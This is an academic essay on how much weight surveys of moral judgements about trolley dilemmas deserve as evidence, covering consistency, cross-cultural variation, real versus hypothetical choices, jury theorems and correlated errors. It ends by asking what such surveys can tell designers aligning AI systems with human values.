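Many people revise inconsistent answers when they get the chance. In the largest of three experiments in *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale, then rated them again. In the first round, they gave the two cases in a pair different ratings 62% of the time. The differences were usually modest, averaging about one point per pair. In the second round, people removed 46% of these inconsistencies and reduced another 17%, but left 30% unchanged and made 7% worse.

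People who saw both cases of a pair on one screen removed 52% of their inconsistencies, while those who saw the cases again on separate screens removed 38%. Also showing people their earlier answers and asking whether they were consistent did not clearly help further. Some respondents recognised an inconsistency but chose not to resolve it.

*Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with samples representative of the United Kingdom, in which people were more likely to recognise inconsistency in someone else's moral judgements than in their own. This supports Kauppinen's claim that colleagues can correct a philosopher's slips, and is a reason to let members of the public discuss their answers with one another. But people can also remove an inconsistency by giving up the correct verdict.

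Comparing cases side by side may also affect how people judge them. The experiments in *Moral preference reversals* compared directly killing one person to save many with indirectly killing one person to save a few. When people judged the acts separately, they rated the direct killing as worse. When they judged them together, they rated the indirect killing as worse, perhaps because the difference in the number of lives saved was easier to see. Unlike the two descriptions of the disease problem, these acts really do differ, and people have to decide how much the extra lives matter. Comparing the acts gives them more information for that decision but may also lead them to pay too much attention to whatever is easiest to compare.

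## Whether answers hold across cultures and match what people do

A moral judgment that stays the same when the question is reworded and the person reconsiders it may still be specific to one country or generation. This matters to anyone who treats a survey as evidence of what people in general judge. The judgment also may not predict well what the person would do if somebody were really about to get hurt, which matters to anyone who wants to learn what people value.

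### The same order everywhere, at different levels

Marc Hauser and his colleagues reported in 2007 that they had found no evidence that culture affects how much more acceptable people find the sacrifice in Switch than in Footbridge. But much of the early research used small samples from few countries outside the West, and cultures with a similar gap between the two cases can still differ in how many people approve of each.

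Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected far more answers through the Moral Machine website, which offered the old trolley cases alongside its dilemmas about self-driving cars. They analysed the answers of 70,000 visitors, at least 200 from each country. Each visitor saw Switch, Loop and Footbridge in a random order and chose what the bystander should do. Averaged over the countries, 81% chose to sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. In all 42 countries, support for the sacrifice was highest in Switch and lowest in Footbridge.

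People's willingness to sacrifice the one varied much more. It was lower in China and Japan than in the United States. But Americans were among the most willing in the West, and the Chinese and Japanese among the least willing in the East, so earlier studies that compared only these countries probably exaggerated the difference between East and West. The gap between Loop and Footbridge also varied between countries, even among those with large samples, which suggests that culture strongly influences answers to Footbridge.

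These visitors were not typical of their countries. Of the roughly 20,000 who described themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Other research has found that men are more willing than women to sacrifice one person for several. It has also found that approval in cases like Footbridge has risen with each generation, to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990. The 51% figure is therefore probably too high for the general population. Young graduates who use the same website may also be more like one another than like their neighbours. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study in which indigenous people in a remote valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to favour the greater good.

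In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs, Protzko and colleagues (2022) investigated what explains the pattern by repeating, in 45 countries, an experiment by Greene. The experiment separates two features combined in Footbridge, the agent's use of bodily force and her intention to use the harm as a means. Bodily force affected people's ratings in the Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries. In the Western group, its effect also depended on whether the agent intended the harm. They could not tell whether this was true in the other two groups, because the result changed with the rules for excluding respondents.

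One of those rules excluded people who already knew the trolley problem. According to *Evaluating the morality of actions found to be culturally universal* (2022), a news report on the study, this rule cut the sample for the trolley cases from 9,844 people to 3,984. About 60% of the otherwise eligible respondents therefore already knew the problem, so even a survey on every inhabited continent may partly measure what people have learned from classes and jokes about trolleys.

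Awad and colleagues think the shared order of the cases reflects basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they give no evidence for this, and different cultures could have arrived at similar norms. Even if the order comes from a shared process, it could be the ingrained response that worried Kamm. The finding about force supports the first premise of Singer's debunking argument, that pushing a man affects us in a way that throwing a switch does not, but it has no bearing on his claim that the difference is morally irrelevant.

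The differences between countries in how willing people are to sacrifice one person to save others may have a social explanation. Awad and colleagues found that people were more willing in countries where it is easier to make new friends and leave old ones (the correlation was 0.67 for Switch and 0.64 for Footbridge). Studies in Western countries have found that people distrust those who approve of such sacrifices, and losing a friend's trust does more harm where friends are hard to replace. If this explains the correlations, some people who answered "do nothing" may have been protecting their reputations. But the correlations come from only 23 countries, and living with that pressure could also change what people sincerely believe.

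### Do different groups have different intuitions?

In 2021, Knobe reviewed many studies of philosophical intuitions and argued that these intuitions are stable across demographic groups. Researchers who agree with him say that most early reports of large differences have failed to replicate. Stephen Stich and Edouard Machery replied in 2022 that differences between groups are pervasive and appear on many kinds of questions.

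Some answers are similar across cultures, while others vary with nationality or education. In a study of 5,268 people, about half thought that people could have free will in a universe where earlier events determine everything, and the split was much the same in every region of the world. But Poles and Lithuanians are more likely than others to judge by a rule's wording rather than its purpose. In a story where two people swap brains, respondents with less education are more likely to say that a person's obligations stay with the body.

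A philosopher can rely on the contrast between people's judgments of the Switch and Footbridge trolley cases, since the evidence that it is stable is strong. The claim that most people condemn the push is less reliable, because the proportion who condemn it changes with country, sex and age.

Knobe claimed that intuitions are stable, but he now accepts an objection from the philosopher Jonathan Weinberg. If half the people in every country say yes and half say no, something must make them answer differently. Nationality may not explain the split, but that only means researchers haven't yet found what does. Once they can sort people by that factor, intuitions will no longer look stable.

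### Two intuitions in one person

Knobe (2026), in *Conflicting Intuitions*, suggests that most people on both sides of such a split may have the same intuitions. In his main example, a town troubled by loud parties bans making music at home after midnight within 50 feet of another person. A woman comes home late and sings to herself, almost inaudibly. Knobe immediately felt both that she had broken the rule and that she had not. He thinks most people feel both, then pick one answer because the survey allows only one.

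Some of his evidence comes from studies that let people give both answers. In the Ship of Theseus puzzle, an owner replaces a ship's planks one at a time, then builds a second ship from the old planks. When researchers made people choose which ship was the original, most of their 25 samples split, often with 60% to 70% choosing the repaired ship. When Vilius Dranseika let people answer that it makes sense to call either ship the original, most chose that answer. In a study of free will, most participants agreed with statements that acting on their own values is enough to make people the ultimate source of their decisions, and also with statements that it is not enough.

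Knobe calls the evidence moderate, and for trolley cases it is mostly indirect. He relies on dual-process theories like Greene's. If both processes finish, the same person should feel both that pushing someone in front of the trolley is right and that it is wrong. Knobe limits the claim to questions that philosophers have long disputed, and doesn't expect people to feel torn about torturing innocent children.

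If Knobe is right, a survey percentage may reflect how people chose between conflicting intuitions they share. Suppose a philosopher feels pulled both ways about Footbridge and concludes, after years of thought, that the bystander may not push. She then reads that 51% of respondents would push. If their intuitions differ from hers, she has some reason to re-examine her starting points. If they started with the same two intuitions and chose between them in a few seconds, Knobe sees no reason why their choice should matter to her. He finds the widespread conflict more interesting, because it suggests that she has found a real philosophical problem and not just a quirk of her own mind.

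This view seems right about the starting points, but it may give the percentages too little weight. If people tend to follow the stronger pull, the drop from 81% in Switch to 51% in Footbridge is some evidence of how strong the pulls are. People also probably have settled ways of resolving the conflict. If they decided by coin toss, about half would give a different answer a week later, but few people reversed their verdict on Footbridge when Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked again. Some people may have stayed consistent because they remembered their first answer.

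But those ways need not be moral. In one experiment on rules, the chance to win money by matching another participant's answer moved people towards the letter of the rule. Knobe infers that people may favour the literal answer partly because they expect others to choose it, even when they also feel the pull of the rule's purpose.

Conflicting intuitions within each person would also complicate Cosker-Rowland's standard. It seemed to exclude Footbridge because too many people approved of the push, but many of them may have felt that pushing was wrong and approved anyway. The intuitions for and against pushing could then both be nearly universal, and no consistent theory can fit both. To test this, researchers would need to ask about each intuition separately instead of making people choose between them.

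### Choices with real victims

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) tested whether people do what their answers suggest in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. They brought 192 students, one at a time, into a laboratory with two cages attached to an electroshock machine. One cage held five mice and the other held one. An experimenter said the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said whether they would press the button.

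Of the students facing real cages, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of the others said they would. This is surprising under Greene's theory, which predicts that a more upsetting situation should make people more reluctant to do harm. His defenders could reply that pressing a button is like throwing the switch, and that the theory predicts the strongest reaction to pushing someone.

The students had also judged ten trolley-style dilemmas beforehand. Among those who only read about the mice, students who approved more of sacrifice in the dilemmas were more likely to say they would press the button. Among those who faced real cages, Bostyn and colleagues could not detect a link between these judgements and pressing it. Students who approved more did have fewer doubts and less discomfort.

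Evans and Brandt criticized this comparison because finding a significant link in one group and none in the other does not establish that the links differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted the point in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, but replied that the experiment was too small for that test and called it "far from conclusive".

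Later experiments did find a link. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants chose whether a painful electric shock would go to two people or to one other person, and this time the shocks were real. According to the abstract, answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately" predicted these choices, though Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

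In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) replaced the people on the tracks with other participants' one-dollar bonuses. The 301 participants had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four or five years earlier. Those who had consistently minimised deaths were more likely to minimise the number of bonuses lost, and those who had not pulled the lever when it would have saved more lives were more likely to let more bonuses be lost. Personality traits that had predicted the hypothetical answers mostly did not predict the real choices. It is impressive that the link lasted four years, but a dollar is a small loss, and many people who would readily pull the lever to save bonuses might hesitate if lives were at stake.

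Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) point out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that the mouse experiment was not the first to make this comparison. In their own earlier study, participants' choices affected how extra meals were distributed to children. According to Awad and colleagues, that study found Chinese participants less willing than British ones to sacrifice one person in Switch. Bostyn and Roets question how closely the choice about meals resembles a trolley case, because the children would have had no extra meals without the experiment, so nobody ended up worse off than before.

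Hypothetical answers seem to be a weak or moderate guide to what a given person will do, but they may still be a reasonable guide to what most people will do. In the mouse experiment, a majority chose to spare the five whether or not the mice were real.

### When people do not believe the story

Respondents may not accept the stated facts of a case. The students in the mouse experiment were, on average, 55% sure that no shock would come, although an experimenter had just told them that it would. To check for this problem, Greene and his colleagues measured how far their respondents had suspended disbelief.

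Disbelief does not always affect the choice. A student who suspected that the machine was fake had the same doubt about both cages, so sparing the five still minimised expected pain. Leaving out the most sceptical students did not change the results.

In Footbridge, by contrast, doubt counts against only one of the options. The fall will surely kill the man, but many people may find it hard to believe that his body would stop a trolley. Let *q* be the probability a respondent gives to its stopping. Then

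expected deaths if the bystander pushes = 1 + 5(1 − *q*)

expected deaths if she does nothing = 5.

Pushing reduces expected deaths whenever *q*, the chance that the push works, is above 20%. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths should therefore approve of the push even if she thinks it has a 50% chance of working, because she would expect 3.5 deaths instead of 5. Another respondent might think it permissible to kill one person only if this saves at least four. She would approve if she accepted the story as told, in which the push saves all five. But if she thinks the push has a 50% chance of working, she expects it to save only 2.5 people, so she answers that it is wrong.

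Her answer is then weak evidence of what she thinks about the stipulated case, and it cannot count against a theory that permits pushing when success is certain. Such doubts might also explain part of the gap between responses to Switch and Footbridge, because people can easily believe that a switch will divert a trolley. Researchers can check this by asking respondents how likely they think each outcome is and seeing whether the gap is smaller among those who believe the stipulated outcomes.

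People also add facts that the description leaves out. Some participants in the shock experiment felt that the pair should take the shock rather than the person sitting alone because, as one explained, the pair had each other. This may be a good reason if suffering is easier to bear in company, though a philosopher comparing one victim with two would probably regard it as a distraction.

### What a gap between answers and actions shows

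When someone's answer and action differ, the answer is sometimes more likely to reflect what she really thinks. Bostyn and colleagues mention a 2012 study in which people were more willing to harm others for money when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical. These people more likely gave in to temptation than decided that hurting someone for money is fine, so their hypothetical answers were probably closer to their moral views.

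In the mouse experiment, it is less clear whether to trust the hypothetical answers or the real choices. Students who saw the animals had a more vivid idea of what was at stake, which Lewis's theory of value would count in favour of their choices. But they had 20 seconds to decide and most felt very uncomfortable, so Rawls would hardly have called their decisions considered judgements. The comparison also doesn't show that anyone acted against a moral judgement. The students who read the description were asked to predict their own behaviour ("Would you press the button?"), so the difference may only show that people are bad at predicting what they will do.

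Even a perfect record of someone's actions would not reveal all her moral judgements. A person who thinks the bystander in Switch may turn the trolley, but need not, can leave the switch alone without contradicting her view. Her inaction looks the same as that of someone who thinks turning the trolley is wrong.

Some apparent inconsistencies disappear once we look at people's reasons. Participants in the shock experiment faced the choice twice, and about a third changed their decision the second time, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. By the second round, some volunteers had already suffered and others had not, so the moral question had changed. A trolley case presents the choice only once, so we can't learn from it how much a respondent cares about taking turns.

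A gap between what people say they would do and what they actually do does not by itself discredit either the answer or the action. How much it matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. Plunkett and Greene, two other critics of the mouse experiment, said that trolley dilemmas are for studying mental processes, such as those that make Footbridge feel different from Switch, and not necessarily for predicting how a particular person will act. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) add that few of us will ever face such a choice, but we all judge the people who do, and hypothetical answers can help explain those judgements.

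An ethicist who uses the Loop case to test a principle wants readers to ignore who has already suffered, who has company and whether the plan might fail, because their verdict might depend on these details rather than on the feature she is testing. A psychologist who wants to predict how doctors will ration ventilators needs to include those details, because they are likely to affect what the doctors do.

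## How much weight agreement among many people adds

One respondent's answer is weak evidence, even about a well-designed case, but the answers of many respondents can add up. Suppose that wrong acts strike a person as wrong 60% of the time, and permissible acts strike her as wrong 40% of the time. Her intuition that an act is wrong then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would move someone from even odds to 60% confidence that it is wrong. If ten people judge equally well, make their mistakes independently and all call the act wrong, their combined ratio is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. For a thousand people, it is 1.5¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁷⁶.

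The ratio is still enormous when the thousand people disagree. If 600 call the act wrong and 400 call it permissible, 400 judgments on each side cancel out, and the remaining 200 give a ratio of about 10³⁵ in favor of the act being wrong. Nobody should be that confident because of a survey in which two-fifths of people disagreed with the majority. The arithmetic is correct, so the problem must be in the assumptions about how well and how independently people judge.

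### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first theorem of this kind in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, it concerns a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Independence: whether one person is right makes no difference to the probability that anyone else is.
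- Competence: everyone has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is above ½.

It follows that a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), and that this probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

In a group of *n* people, the probability that exactly *k* are right is

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. Adding this up for every *k* above *n*/2 gives the probability that the majority is right. For 101 people who are each right 60% of the time, it is about 98%. Their judgements behave like tosses of a coin that slightly favours the truth, and with enough tosses the favoured side almost always wins.

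If the same 101 people are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Adding people makes the majority more reliable if each person is right more than half the time, and less reliable if each is right less than half the time. In ethics, people usually disagree about which of these is true. Someone who trusts the common verdict on Footbridge thinks *p* is above ½ for such cases, and Singer thinks it is below.

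Condorcet also assumed that everyone judges equally well. If new members judge worse than the existing ones, adding them can make the majority less reliable. Suppose three ethicists are each right 80% of the time, so that their majority is right about 90% of the time. Adding two lay people who are right 55% of the time lowers this to about 85%. The loss comes from giving every vote the same weight. Someone who knew each person's accuracy could instead weight the answers by their likelihood ratios, and would not expect additional answers to make their conclusion less reliable.

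The theorem also requires a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this requirement does not commit anyone to moral realism, since a society's existing attitudes could determine the answer before anybody votes. The requirement fits less well with Street's view that two people may have different reasons because they have different values. If each respondent is answering a question about her own reasons, there may be no single correct answer for the majority to find.

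### Different people, same mistake

Researchers can stop respondents from influencing one another by questioning them separately, but the answers may still not be independent, because the same things may have influenced all of them. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from its strut, and one woman, Dawn, who tells it from head movements. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. If the millions say that a chicken is male and Dawn says it is female, an onlooker should think the two sexes equally likely. Everyone who used the strut was bound to give the same answer, so the millions should count as one person, even if none of them has ever met another.

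Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives a general test for when a second opinion adds anything. Suppose X believes a claim and Y agrees. Their combined likelihood ratio is X's ratio multiplied by

P(Y agrees with X if the claim is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X if the claim is false).

A guru's devoted follower is certain to agree with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so the follower's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who follows the guru only 40% of the time, provided that he is just as likely to follow him into error as into truth. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, objects that opinions can sometimes add support even when they are not independent, and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Barnett discusses a related objection from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. A person who copies an answer may first have checked that its source is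 reliable, and learning this gives us more reason to trust the answer. Barnett replies that the evidence is then the favourable check, which would have counted just as much if the person had never copied the answer.

Two people may also agree because both are good at finding the truth. If each is right five times out of six, they must agree at least two-thirds of the time. Their agreement needs another explanation only if it is more frequent than their accuracy alone would produce.

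The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a jury theorem that allows for influences everyone shares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people's common background helps them on 70% of moral questions, where each person has an 80% chance of being right, and misleads them on the other 30%, where each has a 20% chance. One person is then right 62% of the time. A very large group is right about 70% of the time, because its majority is almost always right when the background helps and almost always wrong when it misleads. Someone who knew only the 62% figure and assumed that people judged independently would have expected the majority to be right nearly every time.

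Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, apply similar reasoning to trials. Because the jurors' votes all depend on the same evidence, a large jury cannot correct for misleading evidence. Similarly, a trolley case may provoke the same mistaken reaction in everyone who reads it, although its description fixes the facts and so cannot mislead them about what happened.

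### What a thousand correlated answers are worth

Statisticians measure the cost of correlation by asking how many independent answers would give an equally precise average. Faes, Molenberghs and colleagues (2009), in *The Effective Sample Size and an Alternative Small-Sample Degrees-of-Freedom Method*, derive this number for several kinds of data, including yes-or-no answers. Let *s*² be the variance of a single answer. The average of *m* independent answers has a variance of *s*²/*m*. If *n* answers have an average correlation of *r* with one another, the variance of their average is

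(*s*²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With 1,000 answers and a correlation of 0.1, *m* is 1,000 ÷ 100.9, or about 10. Adding more people hardly helps, because *m* cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 10 here.

| Number of answers | Worth if *r* = 0.01 | Worth if *r* = 0.1 | Worth if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
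| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the upper limits on what we can learn from dependent sources tend to be "remarkably low".

This formula concerns the precision of an average. Putting 10 in place of 1,000 in Condorcet's theorem, which is separate, will not generally give the right probability that the majority is correct. A random sample of 1,000 Americans still measures American opinion quite precisely. The problem comes when someone uses that opinion to estimate something else, such as what is right, because anything that has pushed Americans in general towards a mistake will have pushed the average too.

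The weight of agreement as evidence of moral truth therefore depends on the correlation between people's errors, which nobody can calculate without knowing the right answers. The figure of 0.1 is only an illustration. But even with a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a pair of people, a million answers provide no more evidence than 100 independent ones.

### A bias that everyone shares

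Correlation reduces what each extra respondent adds, and a shared bias can reduce it to nothing. Consider two explanations of a survey in which 80% of people condemn pushing the man in Footbridge. On the first, pushing is wrong and people recognise this. On the second, pushing is permissible but people have an inherited aversion to close-range violence. Suppose that both explanations predict that each respondent has an 80% chance of condemning the push. The probability that *k* out of *n* people will condemn it is then the same on both, so

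likelihood ratio = (0.8ᵏ × 0.2ⁿ⁻ᵏ) ÷ (0.8ᵏ × 0.2ⁿ⁻ᵏ) = 1.

The result is the same for ten respondents as for ten million, because a larger survey would only make us more certain that the true figure is 80%, which both explanations predicted.

A large survey can separate explanations that predict different percentages. Suppose the first explanation predicts that 80% of people will condemn the push, and the bias would make only 70% condemn it. Then 800 condemnations out of 1,000 would favour the first explanation by about 150 billion to one. But nobody has a theory of moral bias precise enough to predict 70% rather than 80%. Greene's theory, for example, is compatible with a wide range of majorities.

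We usually do not know whether a bias has affected people's answers. Suppose a philosopher thinks that even if pushing is permissible, there is a one in five chance of a bias strong enough to produce the survey's result. The result then has a probability of at least 0.2 if pushing is permissible and at most 1 if pushing is wrong, so the likelihood ratio is at most 5. If she began with even odds, no number of respondents should make her more than about 83% confident that pushing is wrong. That is a substantial increase from 50%, but the 177-digit ratio would have made her almost certain. To become more confident, she would need evidence that the bias is absent or weak.

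### Upbringing, evolution and other people's opinions

Upbringing is an obvious source of shared error. Huemer observes that nearly everyone in the modern West finds slavery, infanticide and polygamy clearly wrong, though many societies have accepted each. Plato, Aristotle and Seneca all approved of killing deformed infants. If moral realists are right that each of these practices is either wrong everywhere or wrong nowhere, large majorities in some of these societies must have been mistaken, and asking more of their members would not have revealed the error.

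The same goes for smaller groups such as ethicists. Many of them learned the trolley cases and Thomson's verdicts together as students, and Kauppinen says that philosophers defer somewhat to specialists. To the extent that they do, a hundred philosophers who agree with Thomson provide much weaker evidence than a hundred who reached her verdict separately. Goldman notes that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. For example, he would not advise a novice to side with creationists if they came to outnumber evolutionary scientists.

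It is harder to correct for evolution's influence by surveying a wider range of people, because evolution shaped everyone. If natural selection made people put their own children first, as Street and Huemer suggest, a survey of every country could find that nearly everyone thinks they should do so, without bringing us much closer to knowing whether they are right.

People also adjust their judgements when they learn what others think. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, measured this with 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault. In the study, 2,159 adults each judged two dilemmas and said how confident they were. Some then saw how the forum's users had split, some saw how certain each side had sounded, and some saw both. What they saw summarised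 54,827 verdicts but included none of the users' arguments. A control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged each dilemma again.

| What people saw | Changed verdict or became less confident | Kept verdict and became more confident* |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about others' views | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| How users had split | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

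*Among judgements that did not already have the highest confidence rating.

Among people who saw only the split, those in the minority changed their verdict or lost confidence 27.3% of the time, compared with 7.9% for those in the majority. When people saw both the split and how certain each side was, the certainty of those who agreed with them seemed to protect their confidence, while the certainty of the other side had no clear separate effect. One participant who wavered wrote that an almost even split "leaves me a little uncertain either way".

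The effects are modest, since most judgements did not weaken even when people were in the minority. But people saw each display of strangers' opinions only once, whereas in ordinary life they hear the opinions of friends and family for years. The experiment did not test whether the changes last. Its participants were mostly English speakers, and it deliberately included many divisive dilemmas, so the percentages may not apply to other people or dilemmas.

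Chen and colleagues say that their results do not show whether people's revised judgements were better. A person who becomes less sure on finding herself in the minority may be responding sensibly, as Elga's view of disagreement between equals would suggest. But a researcher who treats her revised answer as new evidence counts the crowd's opinion twice, because her answer already includes it. Researchers can avoid this by recording people's answers before showing them anyone else's. The forum's verdicts may already have this problem, because users can read earlier comments before posting. Chen and colleagues counted comments rather than votes partly because votes tend to follow the majority.

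### When agreement should count for more

In Barnett's example, agreement between one person who judges by the strut and another who judges by head movements would be better evidence than agreement among a million people who all judge by the strut. The million people's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises a probability of 50% to 90%. If the two methods err independently, the pair's agreement has a ratio of 9 × 9, or 81, which raises the same 50% to almost 99%.

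Agreement among people from several societies is often stronger evidence than agreement among the same number of people from one. Suppose 1,000 respondents come equally from ten societies, with a correlation of 0.1 between people in the same society and none between people in different ones. Under the formula that Faes and colleagues derive, each group of 100 is equivalent to 9.2 independent answers, so all 1,000 are equivalent to about 92. A thousand people from just one of these societies would be equivalent to about 10. The correlation between real societies is rarely zero, because they have traded with, conquered and converted one another. Even so, a researcher with a fixed budget will often learn more from a new society than from more people in an old one.

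Huemer compares coherent moral intuitions to the reports of witnesses to a robbery. A detective questions six people separately about the getaway car. Two report the same licence plate, and the other four each report a different one. Although most of the witnesses are wrong, the detective can be fairly sure of the number that two of them gave, because two people would rarely make the same mistake by chance. But a licence plate has millions of possible values, whereas people answering a moral question usually choose between "wrong" and "permissible", so two people who guess will agree half the time. Agreement on a complicated pattern is stronger evidence. Awad and colleagues found the same ordering of trolley cases in 42 countries, which is very unlikely to be chance and so must have some common cause. That agreement doesn't show whether the cause is a moral truth or an inherited aversion,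 just as the matching reports wouldn't support the number if somebody had told both witnesses what to say.

The groups therefore need to differ in whatever might have biased them. Agreement between Christian and Buddhist societies is evidence against a purely Christian explanation, but not against an evolutionary one. Agreement also adds more weight when people accept a claim despite a bias against it. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with company sponsors. An unfavourable conclusion from a company-sponsored study is thus stronger evidence than a favourable one. Similarly, if people who would have to pay for a policy judge that justice requires it, self-interest cannot easily explain their judgement.

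Agreement also counts for more when people have tested the shared view against objections. Barnett imagines a student, Chad, who checks Beth's answer to a logic problem before copying it, and has a 50% chance of finding a mistake if there is one. He is certain to agree if her answer is right and 50% likely to agree if it is wrong, so by Goldman's test his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2, even though the answer came from her. A moral view that a citizens' panel still holds after a day of argument gains support in the same way, provided the panel would have been less likely to keep it if it were false.

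A day of discussion may make twenty people better judges but also much less independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes deliberation as a way of sharing sources. Each member draws on more sources, but different members' judgements come to rest on the same ones. Holding five separate panels of 20 and checking whether they reach the same view would be more informative than holding one panel of 100.

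Agreement would be the strongest evidence if we knew that the cause of the shared intuition tracks the truth. We trust eyewitnesses partly because we know how light from a car reaches a person's eyes. Realists have no comparable account of moral intuition that most philosophers accept, but they can still make progress on particular cases. If an experiment shows that people condemn an act because they have noticed that it would hurt someone, their agreement is stronger evidence than if they condemn it because it looks disgusting. This comparison relies on the further judgement that hurting people matters morally and looking disgusting does not, but hardly anyone would dispute that.

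If values depend on a society's attitudes, as some people think, a shared upbringing need not be a source of error, since it may be how the society came to have its values. If the aim is to learn what a society currently values, the answers of 1,000 randomly chosen members may count as about 1,000 independent pieces of evidence, unless the question's wording, a passing mood or a misunderstanding has swayed many of them in the same direction.

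## What can be inferred about values from judgements

A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people can measure quite precisely what a society now thinks about pushing the man in Footbridge. But someone who wants an AI system to act on people's values may care more about what those people would judge after reflection, or about what is right, and survey answers are much weaker evidence of either.

### What a survey answer is evidence of

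Suppose 800 of the 1,000 say that the bystander may not push. That nearly settles what people now judge. The margin of sampling error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the true figure is very probably between 77% and 83%, unless the wording or order of the questions influenced their answers.

To learn what people would judge after reflection, we also need to know how many would change their minds. Let *a* be the share of those who condemn the push who would come to accept it, and *b* the share of those who accept it who would come to condemn it. Then

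share condemning the push after reflection = 0.8(1 − *a*) + 0.2*b*.

If *a* were 40% and *b* were 10%, the 80% majority would shrink to an even split. The survey measures neither number. A citizens' panel could roughly estimate both, but only for the changes that a day or two of discussion produces.

People's moral judgements are evidence of what is right only to the extent that people can recognise it, and a bias that everyone shares could make that evidence very weak.

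*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible aims for an AI system. It could follow a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, or moral values. These aims can conflict. King Midas got what he asked for, but not what he wanted. Someone who has only known deprivation may want little because she has learnt to expect little, so satisfying her revealed preferences could entrench an injustice. To learn her informed preferences, we would have to correct the ones we observe, and we cannot learn how to do that from observation alone.

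Gabriel also points out that nobody can align an AI system with value itself, only with somebody's beliefs about value. A designer who aims at what is right must therefore still decide whose beliefs to rely on. Gabriel thinks aligning AI with moral beliefs could be worthwhile even if there are no moral facts, because shared moral beliefs help communities to cooperate.

Tests of AI systems can also fail to separate these aims. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish predicting how a population would judge a question from deriving a verdict from a moral theory. A system could do either without the other. It might predict that 80% of people condemn the push but be unable to give a valid argument for their view. Or it might correctly derive from utilitarianism that the bystander should push, a verdict most of the population rejects.

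### Extrapolated volition

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a superintelligent AI should act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish we were. One motive is that people's present judgements may be bad. A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example of ancient Greeks telling such an AI to bring about as many glorious deaths in battle as possible.

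In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Fred has decided on A, but his "volition" is for B, because he would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was. Some answers about Footbridge also depend on factual beliefs. A respondent who condemns the push only because she doubts that the man's body would stop the trolley might approve if she believed it would.

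In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, though he says he is doing it to protect other people and believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because a Fred who hated less would be horrified by it. Similarly, suppose a respondent condemns the push only because physical force upsets her. If she would reject that reaction on reflection, her extrapolated volition would not include the verdict. If she would still endorse the reaction, her volition would include the verdict, even if Singer is right that the reaction is a relic of evolution.

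Yudkowsky describes three things that make a volition hard to act on. "Muddle" is inconsistency, which framing experiments partly measure. "Spread" is how hard it is to predict what the person would come to want. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now.

A survey percentage also leaves out much of what Yudkowsky would need to combine people's volitions. For him, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, but people who tick "wrong" or "permissible" do not record how strongly they feel. He would also require more agreement for the AI to act than for it to hold back.

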